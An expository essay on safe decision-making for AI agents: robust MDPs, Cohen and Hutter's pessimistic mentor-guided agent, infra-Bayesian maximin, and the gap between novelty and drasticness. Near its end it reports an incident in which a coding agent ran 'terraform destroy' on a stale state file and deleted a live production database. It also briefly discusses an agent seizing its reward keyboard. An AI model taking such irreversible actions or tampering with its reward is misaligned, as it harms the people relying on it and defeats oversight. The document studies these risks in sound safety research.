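A robust decision process works like a Markov decision process, except that the agent has a set of candidates for the transition probabilities instead of a single estimate. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, attaches a set P(s, a) of possible next-state distributions to each state and action. The agent applies maximin to these candidates, as if an opponent saw its policy and then chose the worst probabilities. A robust Bellman equation gives the value of each state:

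V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of E_p[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

A designer can build the sets from data. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, include every distribution that makes the recorded transitions likely enough. They show that finding the robust policy then takes only slightly more computation than finding the ordinary one. They warn that giving each probability its own interval can represent statistical uncertainty poorly and make the policy very conservative.

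Suppose that any action by the server agent might cause an outage with a payoff of −20, and that the agent considers every outage rate up to the upper 95 per cent confidence bound.

| Action | Recorded outages | Highest plausible rate | Worst expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: restart a service | 0 of 400 | 0.7% | 4.8 |
| B: migrate to a new system | 0 of 4 | 52.7% | −6.3 |
| C: use a cheap provider | 40 of 400 | 12.8% | 6.2 |
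| D: delete old backups | 0 of 400 | 0.7% | 7.8 |

The agent deletes the backups because the candidate worlds differ only in their outage rates, and losing a backup doesn't count as a harm in any of them.

The robust Bellman equation also requires what Iyengar calls rectangularity, which means that the opponent's choice for one state and action doesn't restrict its choices elsewhere. Iyengar acknowledges that this assumption isn't always appropriate. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows why with an example. An agent chooses between two actions at every second step. One always leads to a reward of 1 and the other never does, but the agent doesn't know which is which. With a discount factor of 0.9, choosing at random every time is worth about 2.4, while trying one action and then repeating whichever works is worth about 4.3. But if the opponent can set the result of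 each action separately, it can make both fail, and every policy is worth 0.

Without rectangularity, the problem is much harder. The best policy may depend on the whole history. Grand-Clément shows that even finding the worst case for a fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem.

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) make the more basic objection that robust methods assume the agent knows the approximate transition probabilities in every state. To learn them, the agent would have to observe every failure it is meant to avoid.

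### A pessimist with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's idealised agent starts with a countable set of world-models. Each model predicts the agent's observations and rewards after any history of actions, so it can describe a world that changes over time and may never return to the same state. The agent gives every model a prior probability and updates it by Bayes' rule.

At each step, the agent ranks the models by their current probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds a fraction β. It then follows the policy with the best worst-case expected return among the models it has kept. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Cohen and Hutter rescale the return to the same range. For example, the server agent might have four models:

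| World-model | Probability | Value of migrating | Value of restarting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 7% | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3% | 0 | 0.5 |

With β = 0.8, the agent keeps the first two models and migrates, because the worst-case value of migrating is 0.8. With β = 0.95, it also keeps the third model, which lowers that value to 0.3, so it restarts a service instead. The average value of migrating is still about 0.8, but once the agent keeps a model, it ignores how improbable that model is.

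An agent this cautious would explore very little, so a mentor does the exploring. The mentor can be a person or a policy known to be safe. Before acting, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value of following that mentor in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor for that action. For example, if the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the mentor's policy has a value of 0.9 and the agent's worst-case value is 0.5, the agent defers 20 per cent of the time. It also defers whenever its worst-case value is 0 under every policy.

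Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's own policy does at least as well as the mentor's in the limit, while the chance of a query falls towards 0. If the mentor's policy kept looking better, the agent would keep deferring and see the results of the mentor's actions. The models it keeps would come to agree on those results, and the agent could then plan to do equally well.

The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter explain that nobody can bound an agent's total loss in a fully general environment, because a single action may trap it permanently.

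### Avoiding what has never happened

The main safety result concerns unprecedented events. An event E is any condition that a program can check from the agent's history and next action, within set limits on time and memory. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, unless the mentor chose the action, is at least

1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w(μ)),

where μ is the true world, w(μ) is its prior probability and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event.

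The proof uses a rival world-model, μ_E, which matches the true world until E happens and predicts a reward of 0 forever afterwards. The constant c_E is the rival's prior probability divided by that of the true model. Until E happens, both models make the same predictions, so the ratio between their probabilities stays at c_E.

The models the agent discards have a combined probability below 1 − β, so it keeps the rival as long as the rival's probability is above 1 − β. Any policy whose next action causes E is then worth 0 in the worst case. The agent instead picks a policy with a positive worst-case value or, if there is none, defers to the mentor.

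This protection fails only if misleading observations lower the true model's probability, which also lowers the rival's. By a standard inequality, the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k.

Suppose that c_E is 0.01 and w(μ) is 0.1, so the rival starts with a probability of 0.001. To limit the chance of failure to at most 1 per cent, the agent must keep the rival even after its probability has fallen almost a hundredfold, to just above 0.00001. This requires β = 0.99999. At β = 0.999 the formula gives 0, which is no guarantee.

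The agent doesn't need a description of E. The same β also protects against every other event with an equal or larger c_E, because the proof requires only that the true model keep enough probability. But few events can have a c_E as large as 0.01, because probabilities add up to 1. If the true model starts with 0.1, at most 900 other models can start with 0.001 or more.

With a prior based on description length, like the one in the theorem about imitators, an event that takes 20 bits to describe has a c_E of about one in a million. Keeping the chance of failure to 1 per cent would then require a β of about 0.999999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor choose all the actions at first, which could raise the probability of the true model considerably but would not change c_E.

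### The last backup

Suppose that each of the 400 recorded deletions left at least one newer backup, so the event "no backup remains" has never happened. With a high enough β, Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps a world-model in which all reward stops once the last backup is gone. It therefore leaves that backup alone unless the mentor chooses to delete it. A count-based penalty would not protect the last backup, because it depends only on how often the company has used the command, not on what the command would do this time.

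The agent must be able to tell from its history how many backups remain. Even then, it might delete all but one, unless "only one backup remains" is also unprecedented and has a large enough c_E.

Cohen and Hutter add that the agent has no reason to cause an unprecedented event as a step towards later reward, since in the rival world no reward follows. They also argue, more tentatively, that pessimism would discourage an agent from tampering with its reward. For example, people might type the reward at a keyboard. In one plausible world-model, the reward is whatever number someone enters, and in another it depends on how satisfied those people are. Seizing the keyboard brings high reward in the first model and low reward in the second, so a pessimistic agent that still considers both plausible would probably leave the keyboard alone. Cohen and Hutter say they have not settled this question.

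### The price of respecting precedent

The agent avoids harmless new events as well as disasters. Installing a new kind of server and reaching the thousandth step are both unprecedented events. If the agent keeps a model in which rewards stop at step 1,000, every action at that step is worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent defers to the mentor. The next reward then rules the model out, since Cohen and Hutter assume that the true reward is always positive. With a higher β, the agent considers more models of this kind, which should make it ask for help more often early on.

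The theorem stops protecting against harmful events in the same way. If someone once deleted the last backup and the rewards continued, that refutes the rival model, and the theorem no longer prevents the agent from deleting the last backup again. Likewise, the company's four migrations have ruled out a world in which every migration is fatal, but they haven't ruled out one in which migrating a large database is fatal.

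The mentor must be safe, because whatever the mentor does sets a precedent. But the mentor doesn't have to recognise when the agent's plan is dangerous. Cohen and Hutter see this as an advantage over schemes in which a supervisor must intervene in time.

In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 0.5. They prove that, whatever β is, the agent's long-run share of heads stays above one half, so the agent does not simply copy its mentor. An observer who suspects a slight bias towards heads will eventually become 99 per cent certain of it, which would be unlikely if the mentor made every choice.

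The observer is sure to become nearly certain, and this is itself an unprecedented event. According to the theorem, the agent's choice is unlikely to trigger it when β is close to 1, so one of the mentor's tosses most likely does. The guarantee has a gap because it covers only the final step. The server agent could delete every backup but one, and an unsuspecting mentor could then delete the last.

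Cohen and Hutter see the coin example as partly good news, because the agent has found a way to do better than its mentor. They expect larger gains over human mentors, because people often miss patterns that are 99 per cent likely to be real, and a 99 per cent pessimistic agent should be able to exploit them. But at β = 0.99, the safety bound guarantees nothing for an event with a c_E of 0.01, even if the agent starts out certain of the true world. An agent with β = 0.99999 would need far stronger evidence before it relied on a pattern, so it might keep much less of this advantage.

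### Approximating the ideal agent

Cohen and Hutter's algorithm for approximating the agent examines every possible history up to a planning horizon. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, the horizon is 459 steps. Even with two actions, two observations and two rewards at each step, there are about 10⁴¹⁴ histories. Cohen and Hutter say the agent is tractable only with very simple sets of models, and hope it will inspire practical approximations.

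Among practical methods, pessimistic offline methods are the most similar to this kind of planning. Ni and colleagues describe many of them, including MOPO, as robust planning with different sets of plausible models. The HALT state in MOReL resembles the rival world, but the agent enters it only where the models disagree. Models that have learned from the same 400 deletions may all make the same prediction for deleting the last backup, in which case the agent would not enter HALT.

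Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids that deletion because its prior includes a model that predicts disaster without evidence. Ordinary training does not lead a network to make such a prediction. A designer could add disaster models to an ensemble, but would again need a list of possible harms to decide which events the models should cover.

More limited settings allow stronger guarantees about performance. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy that bounds an agent's total loss in a Markov decision process that may contain traps. The bound requires an expert mentor and a finite set of models that includes the true one.

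Cohen and Hutter's theorems also rely on this last condition, called realizability, that the true world is among the models the agent considers. Including every computable world makes the assumption almost harmless, but nobody could run the resulting agent. A practical agent would consider far fewer models, and the real world, which includes the agent itself, may be more complicated than any of them. The safety proof would then fail, because there would be no true model for the rival to copy. Infra-Bayesianism, another theory based on maximin, is an attempt to do without realizability.

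## Infra-Bayesian maximin reasoning

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have been developing infra-Bayesianism since 2020. Like Cohen and Hutter's agent, infra-Bayesian agents plan for the worst case, but each infra-Bayesian hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

An ordinary Bayesian agent divides its probability among complete descriptions of the environment. The usual proofs that it will learn to act well assume realizability, meaning that one of these descriptions is true. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) argue that this assumption is unrealistic for an agent in the physical world, because any set of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be too large to work with.

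*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes a further problem that arises when agents learn about each other. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may lie outside it. If Alice uses such a strategy, none of Bob's hypotheses describes how she plays.

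The server agent could face the same problem. Suppose it must choose between two providers each day, and an attacker with a copy of its program disables whichever one it is about to use. Each evening the agent sees which provider failed, but all its hypotheses give each provider a fixed daily chance of failure. After 100 days it estimates that each provider fails about half the time, yet it has suffered 100 outages. More data won't help, because every hypothesis assumes that failures don't depend on the agent's choice. If it had chosen by tossing a coin that the attacker couldn't predict, it would have suffered about 50 outages.

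### Ellsberg's urn

Worst-case reasoning about unknown probabilities is much older than infra-Bayesianism. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A bet on a colour pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is that colour.

| Bet | Possible chance of winning | Worst-case value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
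| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |

Many people prefer red to black, and also prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. Comparing the bets by their worst-case values explains both choices, whereas no single probability for black can, since the first choice requires it to be below 1/3 and the second above 1/3.

In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this into a general rule called maxmin expected utility, which applies maximin to expected utility over a set of probability distributions. They derived it from axioms about preferences. Under one axiom, an agent that is indifferent between two bets should like a coin toss between them at least as much as either. In the urn, a bet on black or a bet on yellow has no chance of winning in the worst case, but a coin toss between them wins with probability 1/3 whatever the proportions.

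The set doesn't have to contain every possibility. If the agent had good reason to think that between 20 and 40 of the balls were black, a bet on black would be worth 20/90, or about 0.22. A larger set makes the agent more cautious. Kosoy (2024) stresses in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that the imagined opponent who picks the worst distribution is only a mathematical way to express aversion to Knightian uncertainty.

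### Hypotheses that leave things open

Infra-Bayesianism combines the worst-case rule with reinforcement learning. In the simplest version, a hypothesis gives a set of possible outcome distributions for each action. Each time the agent acts, the outcome may come from any distribution in the set, and which one may depend on what the agent has done before.

Kosoy illustrates this with a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents drive to either the beach or the cinema, and both roads cross a third road. A hypothesis specifies the average number of trips on the third road and the average total from the residential area, but not how the residents divide between beach and cinema, which might depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

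Suppose 1,000 residents drive each day, 500 drivers use the third road, and each set of lights has a 60-second cycle. If the city divides every cycle equally, drivers wait 15,000 seconds in total, regardless of how many residents go to the beach or the cinema. If the city expects 900 residents at the beach, it might shorten the red light on the beach road to 20 seconds and lengthen the one on the cinema road to 40. The total would then be about 12,700 seconds if the forecast is right, but about 21,700 if everyone goes to the cinema. The maximin choice is therefore the equal division.

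Robust decision processes also use sets of distributions, but the agent usually knows those sets in advance. An infra-Bayesian agent has to learn which hypothesis holds. In the traffic example, it can learn the two averages without ever learning to predict the weather or the films.

### Updating without abandoning the plan

A set of distributions is not enough once the agent has to revise its beliefs after an observation. Suppose an alarm sounds on half of all days. On those days the server agent must either migrate or restart a service, and on the other days it has nothing to decide. It considers two worlds possible and has no grounds for assigning them probabilities.

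| | Payoff in world 1 | Payoff in world 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No alarm | 10 | 0 |
| Alarm, and the agent migrates | 10 | 3 |
| Alarm, and the agent restarts a service | 2 | 10 |

In the morning, a plan to migrate has an expected payoff of 10 in world 1 and 1.5 in world 2. A plan to restart has 6 and 5, so the agent plans to restart because the worst case is better. Then the alarm sounds, which was equally likely in both worlds and so isn't evidence for either. But if the agent updates each world separately, the worst case is now 3 for migrating and 2 for restarting. It abandons its plan and migrates, much as the CVaR agent abandoned its morning plan.

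The two calculations differ because the morning plan took quiet days into account. The payoff in World 2 is zero on those days, so a good payoff in that world after an alarm was especially valuable. Separate updates discard the information about quiet days.

Kosoy and Appel keep it by pairing each measure with a constant. A measure is a probability distribution multiplied by a weight, so its total can be less than 1. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the value of a plan with return f as

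λ · E_μ[f] + b,

where μ is the distribution, λ is the weight and b is the constant. After an observation, the agent keeps only the part of the measure that agrees with it. It then adds to b the expected return from the histories that did not occur.

After the alarm, both worlds have a weight of 0.5. World 1 has a constant of 0.5 × 10 = 5, and world 2 has a constant of 0. Migrating is therefore worth 5 + 5 = 10 in world 1 and 1.5 + 0 = 1.5 in world 2, while restarting is worth 1 + 5 = 6 in world 1 and 5 + 0 = 5 in world 2. These values are the same as in the morning, so the agent keeps to its plan. A final rescaling of the whole set doesn't change the ranking.

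The weights matter when the evidence is more likely in one world than in the other. If the alarm had a 50 per cent probability in world 1 and a 1 per cent probability in world 2, the weights would be 0.5 and 0.01, reflecting the stronger support for world 1. Without the constants, and with positive payoffs, the small weight would make every action look bad in world 2, so the less likely world would usually determine the worst case. World 2's constant prevents this by including its payoffs from the other 99 per cent of cases. When the set contains only one measure, the rule reduces to ordinary Bayesian updating.

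Kosoy's reason for still considering quiet days after the alarm has sounded is that learning guarantees are defined relative to the agent's starting beliefs, so an agent designed to meet them should stay consistent with those beliefs. This is a good reason for a designer who wants the guarantees, but it doesn't prove that every rational agent must reason this way.

### A prior over hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent can consider many hypotheses, each with its own set of distributions, and give them prior probabilities. The value of a policy π is then

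V(π) = Σ wᵢ · (lowest expected return of π under hypothesis i),

where wᵢ is the probability of hypothesis i. The agent averages over hypotheses and assumes the worst only within each one.

The agent's caution depends heavily on whether a danger has its own hypothesis or belongs to the same set as ordinary conditions. Suppose a hidden attacker might use a company's spare servers against the company. Carrying on as usual is worth 10 if there is no attacker and 0 if there is one, while wiping the spare servers is worth 4 either way. If both possibilities belong to one set, carrying on has a worst case of 0, so the agent wipes the servers. If the attacker is a separate hypothesis with a probability of 10 per cent, carrying on has an expected value of 9, so the agent leaves the servers alone. It would wipe them only if that probability exceeded 60 per cent.

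Maximin can lead to drastic actions as well as prevent them. For example, an agent guarding against an opponent may destroy resources so that the opponent cannot use them.

### The paralysis objection

A common objection is that a worst-case reasoner could hardly do anything. Anyone might have a stroke in the next few seconds, but people don't choose plans based on how well those plans would work if that happened.

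Part of the answer follows from the formula for V(π). If the agent is doomed under some hypothesis whatever it does, every policy has the same value under that hypothesis, so the hypothesis doesn't affect the choice. But dangers rarely make every policy equally bad. Someone about to have a stroke might prefer to spend the time saying goodbye, and if the same set included both a stroke and an ordinary afternoon, even a small advantage of this kind could determine which policy the agent chooses.

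Kosoy replies that a hypothesis can put an upper limit on the chance of a stroke while leaving other things unspecified. The agent can learn that this hypothesis holds and plan accordingly, so it assumes the worst only about what it cannot learn. This answers the objection that maximin reasoning would paralyze the agent, if such a hypothesis is available and the agent can learn it.

Learning an upper limit on the risk of a rare disaster from experience alone takes a long time. After 400 days without a disaster, the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on the daily risk is still about 0.7 per cent. Reducing it to one in a million would take about 3 million disaster-free days. Until then, the agent's behaviour depends heavily on its prior.

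Suppose the server agent thinks that migrating has a payoff of 9, or −1,000 if a disaster hypothesis is true. If that hypothesis has a probability of 1 per cent, the expected payoff of migrating is 0.99 × 9 − 10 = −1.1, so an agent that maximises expected value restarts a service instead, for a payoff of 5. At 0.1 per cent, the expected payoff of migrating is about 8, and the agent migrates. Cohen and Hutter's agent would use the disaster model to value migrating at either probability, as long as it kept that model.

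### What an infra-Bayesian agent can learn

Learning guarantees usually limit regret, the reward lost while learning. Kosoy measures it against the highest worst-case reward an agent could achieve if it knew the true hypothesis. In the traffic example, that means comparing the city with one that always divides its cycles equally, which is an easier standard to meet than a city that knows each day's traffic in advance.

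For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy proves that regret over N rounds grows roughly as √N, apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore falls to about a tenth when the agent has 100 times as many rounds. The bound doesn't depend on the number of actions, which may be infinite.

Appel and Kosoy reduce the result's dependence on the number of unknown parameters. They also extend √T regret to multi-step tasks that restart after each of T episodes, where the best previous bound grew as T^(2/3). Under that older bound, 100 times as many episodes would reduce the average loss only to about a fifth.

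Their estimation method works like a prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's predictions are far from anything the hypothesis allows. Another bettor, a pessimist, profits when the market predicts more reward than the agent receives. The market sets its predictions to keep the bettors' total wealth constant, so no bettor can keep profiting forever. This limits inaccurate predictions and excessive optimism about reward.

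Low regret also keeps the agent from being needlessly cautious. A vague hypothesis and a precise one can both be true of the same world. For example, the cheap provider (C) has a worst-case value of 1 if it has at most 30 outages in 100 uses, and 7 if it has at most 10. When both hypotheses are true, an agent with low regret under both must eventually earn an average of about 7 or more.

Not every set of hypotheses allows low regret. Kosoy reports that simple hypotheses stating only a minimum expected reward often have poor regret bounds, so the agent usually needs to observe more than its reward. Computation is also an obstacle. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm with √T regret, but it requires rewards to be linear, actions and outcomes to lie within balls, and hypotheses to consist of linear equations about average outcomes. They also report that several small generalisations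 of this setting are NP-hard.

How these agents learn affects how cautious they are. Kosoy's algorithm keeps every hypothesis that the evidence hasn't ruled out, picks the one with the highest worst-case reward, and repeats the best action for that hypothesis until it can rule out more hypotheses. Kosoy and Pathak use the same principle, known as optimism in the face of uncertainty.

If migrating would yield at least 9 under one remaining hypothesis but could yield −20 under another, an optimistic server agent would migrate to find out which was true. The agent assumes that the most favorable hypothesis is true, but expects the worst outcome that hypothesis allows.

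### The first working agent

Aryal and colleagues present what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. The agent handles only tasks with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. Unlike the optimistic learners, it takes the action with the best worst-case value.

One test has two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and both probabilities may change before every play. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average payout of at least 0.4, even if the first has paid better so far, because past results don't help predict the next play. Compared with the best choice, a Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first machine can lose up to 0.5 per play, while the infra-Bayesian agent can lose at most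 0.3. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also choose the second machine.

The more informative test includes a possible catastrophe. One machine pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying machine also has a small chance of a payoff of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign a probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents start with a probability of either 99 or 1 per cent. The Bayesian agents in the results below always take the action with the highest expected payoff.

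| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 4.0% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 65.0% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a very wrong prior. In mostly safe worlds, its regret was about 100 times that of the Bayesian agent. The machines' expected rewards there differ by 0.4 per play, so its regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 plays of the worse machine. The agent could not discover that the world was safe because the evidence would have come from the machine it avoided.

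The advantage in risky worlds also depends on an extreme comparison. The regret figures fit runs of 100 plays with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per play of the dangerous machine. In a risky world, that machine's average payoff is 0.7 − 10 = −9.3, compared with 0.3 for the other machine. A Bayesian agent that knew the dangerous machine paid better without a catastrophe would still avoid it if it assigned more than a 4 per cent probability to the world being risky. An ordinary prior of 5 or 10 per cent would have made the agent about as cautious, although someone would have had to choose that prior.

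Aryal and colleagues also tested a version of Newcomb's problem, in which the rewards depend on a prediction of the agent's policy. One box always holds 1, and a second holds 10 only if the predictor expected the agent to take that box alone. The agent correctly took only the second box when the predictor was more than 55 per cent accurate. The method can therefore plan for an environment that responds to its policy, as the attacker on the two providers did. But the agent already knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so the test did not involve learning.

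### Traps

In the test with the slot machines, the agent loses 1,000 in a catastrophe but can continue to play. A trap in the stricter sense is a state the agent can never leave. Cohen raised the similarity between infra-Bayesianism and his work with Hutter in an online discussion with Kosoy. She replied that the two were very different. In her view, Cohen uses pessimism to avoid traps and assumes realizability, while infra-Bayesianism deals with cases where realizability fails and is, to a first approximation, unrelated to traps. Cohen agreed that his proofs assume realizability, but pointed out that the two kinds of agent choose actions in similar ways. Kosoy accepted that both use maximin and thought that someone might be able to merge the two approaches.

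An agent cannot guarantee low regret if its environment may contain traps. Suppose one of two buttons gives a reward of 1 at every step and the other ends all reward permanently. An agent that doesn't know which is which has at least a 50 per cent chance of pressing the wrong one in one of the two possible worlds. Its expected regret there over N steps is at least N/2, so its average regret per step never falls below 1/2. The theorems of Kosoy, Appel and Pathak avoid this problem because each round or episode offers the same choices as the one before. An agent that cannot start again needs a different kind of protection, such as Cohen and Hutter's mentor.

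Infra-Bayesianism still adds to Cohen and Hutter's account of cautious agency, because it can make an agent cautious without a model that predicts disaster. Suppose daily payoffs lie between 0 and 10, and deleting a company's last backup would free storage and raise the daily payoff from 5 to 8 for 100 days. Under one hypothesis, business continues as usual after the deletion. Another describes only days on which a backup exists and leaves everything else open. Under this second hypothesis, keeping the backup is worth 500, but deleting it has a worst-case value of 0, because nothing rules out a payoff of 0 on every day afterwards.

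Whether the agent deletes the backup depends on how it uses the two hypotheses. If it averages over them, deletion is worth 800 times the probability of business as usual, so it keeps the backup unless that probability is above 62.5 per cent. Records from days with a backup cannot change that probability, because both hypotheses make the same predictions for those days. An optimistic learner acts on the hypothesis under which deletion is worth 800, and deletes the last backup to find out whether that hypothesis is true.

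## Why unfamiliar to the network does not mean drastic in the world

Penalties on unfamiliar actions steer the server agent away from the reversible migration (B), which has 4 records, and towards deleting old backups (D), which has 400. Novelty and drasticness can also differ in real systems, because an action's novelty depends on the network and its training data, not on how drastically the action changes the world.

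### Defining novelty and drasticness

A neural network converts each input x, such as a state together with a proposed action, into a list of numbers φ(x), its internal representation. One measure of novelty is the distance from the nearest training example,

novelty(x) = min over i of ‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖,

where the xᵢ are the training examples. Another is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability that a model of the training data gives to x.

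An action is drastic if its effects are large or hard to undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) lists conditions for undoing an AI agent's action exactly. The earlier state must be fully recorded, whoever has to restore it must already be able to do so without help, and no outsider must have seen the change or acted on it. None of these conditions depends on how often the agent has taken the action before, so an unfamiliar action need not be drastic, and a familiar one can be.

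| | Not drastic | Drastic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar to the network | B: migrate to a new system, with a way back; write an oddly named file to an empty test folder | Install untested firmware that permanently disables every server |
| Familiar to the network | A: restart a service | D: delete old backups; email a customer list to the wrong address |

A penalty on novelty discourages everything in the top row, including the harmless test file, and leaves the bottom row alone.

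### Information that training leaves out

A network learns features that help it predict its training targets. Suppose the company had between 1 and 20 backups left after each of the 400 recorded deletions, and the reward was 8 every time. A network can predict these rewards perfectly without representing the number of backups. If it doesn't represent that number, deleting the last backup has the same φ as deleting one of many, so its novelty is 0.

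A language model retains much more, because it learns to predict text on almost every subject, including backups. But it too learns features because they help to predict text, and those features may not include whether a particular command can be undone on a particular machine.

Training can also push a network to map different inputs to the same features, a problem called feature collapse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies networks that pass their features to a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. The training objective favors a small determinant of the matrix of similarities between examples. For two examples with similarity k, ignoring noise, that determinant is 1 − k². Its logarithm is −0.01 at k = 0.1 and −3.9 at k = 0.99, so moving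 the features closer together improves the objective. In a two-dimensional illustration, the network squeezed the whole plane onto a line, and a point far from all the training data landed on top of the training points.

To measure the damage, van Amersfoort and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They recorded how often a classifier assigned higher uncertainty to a random house number than to a random CIFAR-10 photograph. Guessing would score 0.5. One method scored 0.498 even though it classified 93.6 per cent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The same method scored 0.959 with a constraint that keeps distances between features roughly in line with distances between inputs. A second method improved from 0.876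 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained versions also used different network architectures, which may explain part of the gain.

Even a perfect version of this constraint would measure only how different two inputs look. The command `rm -r ./data` deletes a folder inside the current directory, while `rm -r /data` deletes one at the top level of the disk. They differ by one character, so a constraint that stops small input changes from causing large feature changes would keep their features close together.

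### Foreign images that look likelier than the training data

Using probability instead of distance doesn't avoid the problem. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained an image model called Glow on one set of images and then calculated the likelihood it assigned to images from another. They reported the results in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each number in an image. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood.

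| Training set | Training images | New images of the same kind | Foreign images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |

In both cases the model assigned higher likelihoods to the foreign images than to its own training data. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap between new CIFAR-10 images and house numbers is about 3,300 bits per image. The whole distribution of likelihoods was higher for the foreign images, so outliers did not cause the gap. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern with two other kinds of generative model. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to house numbers.

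They attribute the effect partly to how much the pixel values vary. For example, if a model expects 3,072 independent, normally distributed numbers with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the log-density of an image is a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum averages 3,072 for the training images. Unfamiliar images with the same mean and half the variance have a sum of about 1,536, so their log-density is about 768 nats higher. An image with every value at 0 would score highest, even if the training data contained nothing like it.

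Treating an unusually high likelihood as a warning too only partly solves the problem. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests whether the likelihood of a batch is close to the model's usual value, but this test still fails for some pairs of datasets. When Glow was trained on celebrity photographs, the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images were even closer to the usual value than those of new celebrity photographs, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR-10 images and accept the celebrity photographs.

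These image models are old and small, so their error rates are weak evidence about current systems. They do show that a novelty score can fail even when it is used only to detect novelty, not danger.

### Uncertainty in language-model agents

Recent tests on language-model agents mostly measure whether uncertainty predicts task failure. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, ran three experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the current step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only late, when an agent may already have changed many things.

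The probabilities a model assigns to its own words have a similar weakness. *TRACER* (2026) notes that they can stay high while an agent repeats itself in a loop or misuses a tool, so its method also looks for repetition and for mismatches between what an agent did and what happened next. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) carries uncertainty about an early result over to the later steps that depend on it, and reports detecting failures earlier than other methods.

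Better failure prediction is useful, but it does not measure how drastic an action is. If the server agent sets out to delete every backup and does so without an error, an accurate estimate of its chance of success would have been close to 1.

### Routine commands that deleted live data

In February 2026, a routine command had extraordinary effects because its context had changed. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, alexeyondata describes using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up a new website with Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file listing what it manages. The site's owner had changed computers and left the state file behind, so Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began creating duplicates.

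The owner stopped it and asked the agent to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it, which replaced the current state file with an older one that covered a live course platform. It then proposed running `terraform destroy` as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed logical to the owner, so he let the agent run it. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automated snapshots. The database held two and a half years of coursework, with 1,943,200 rows in one table alone.

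With the newer state file, the same command would have removed only the duplicates. The earlier steps were also ordinary. The agent had created resources, listed them, deleted some and unpacked an archive. Nobody measured how familiar the command was to the model, but it is a standard part of a widely used program. It was dangerous because the agent had just replaced the state file. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, likewise finds that they tend to act before reading the files their work depends on.

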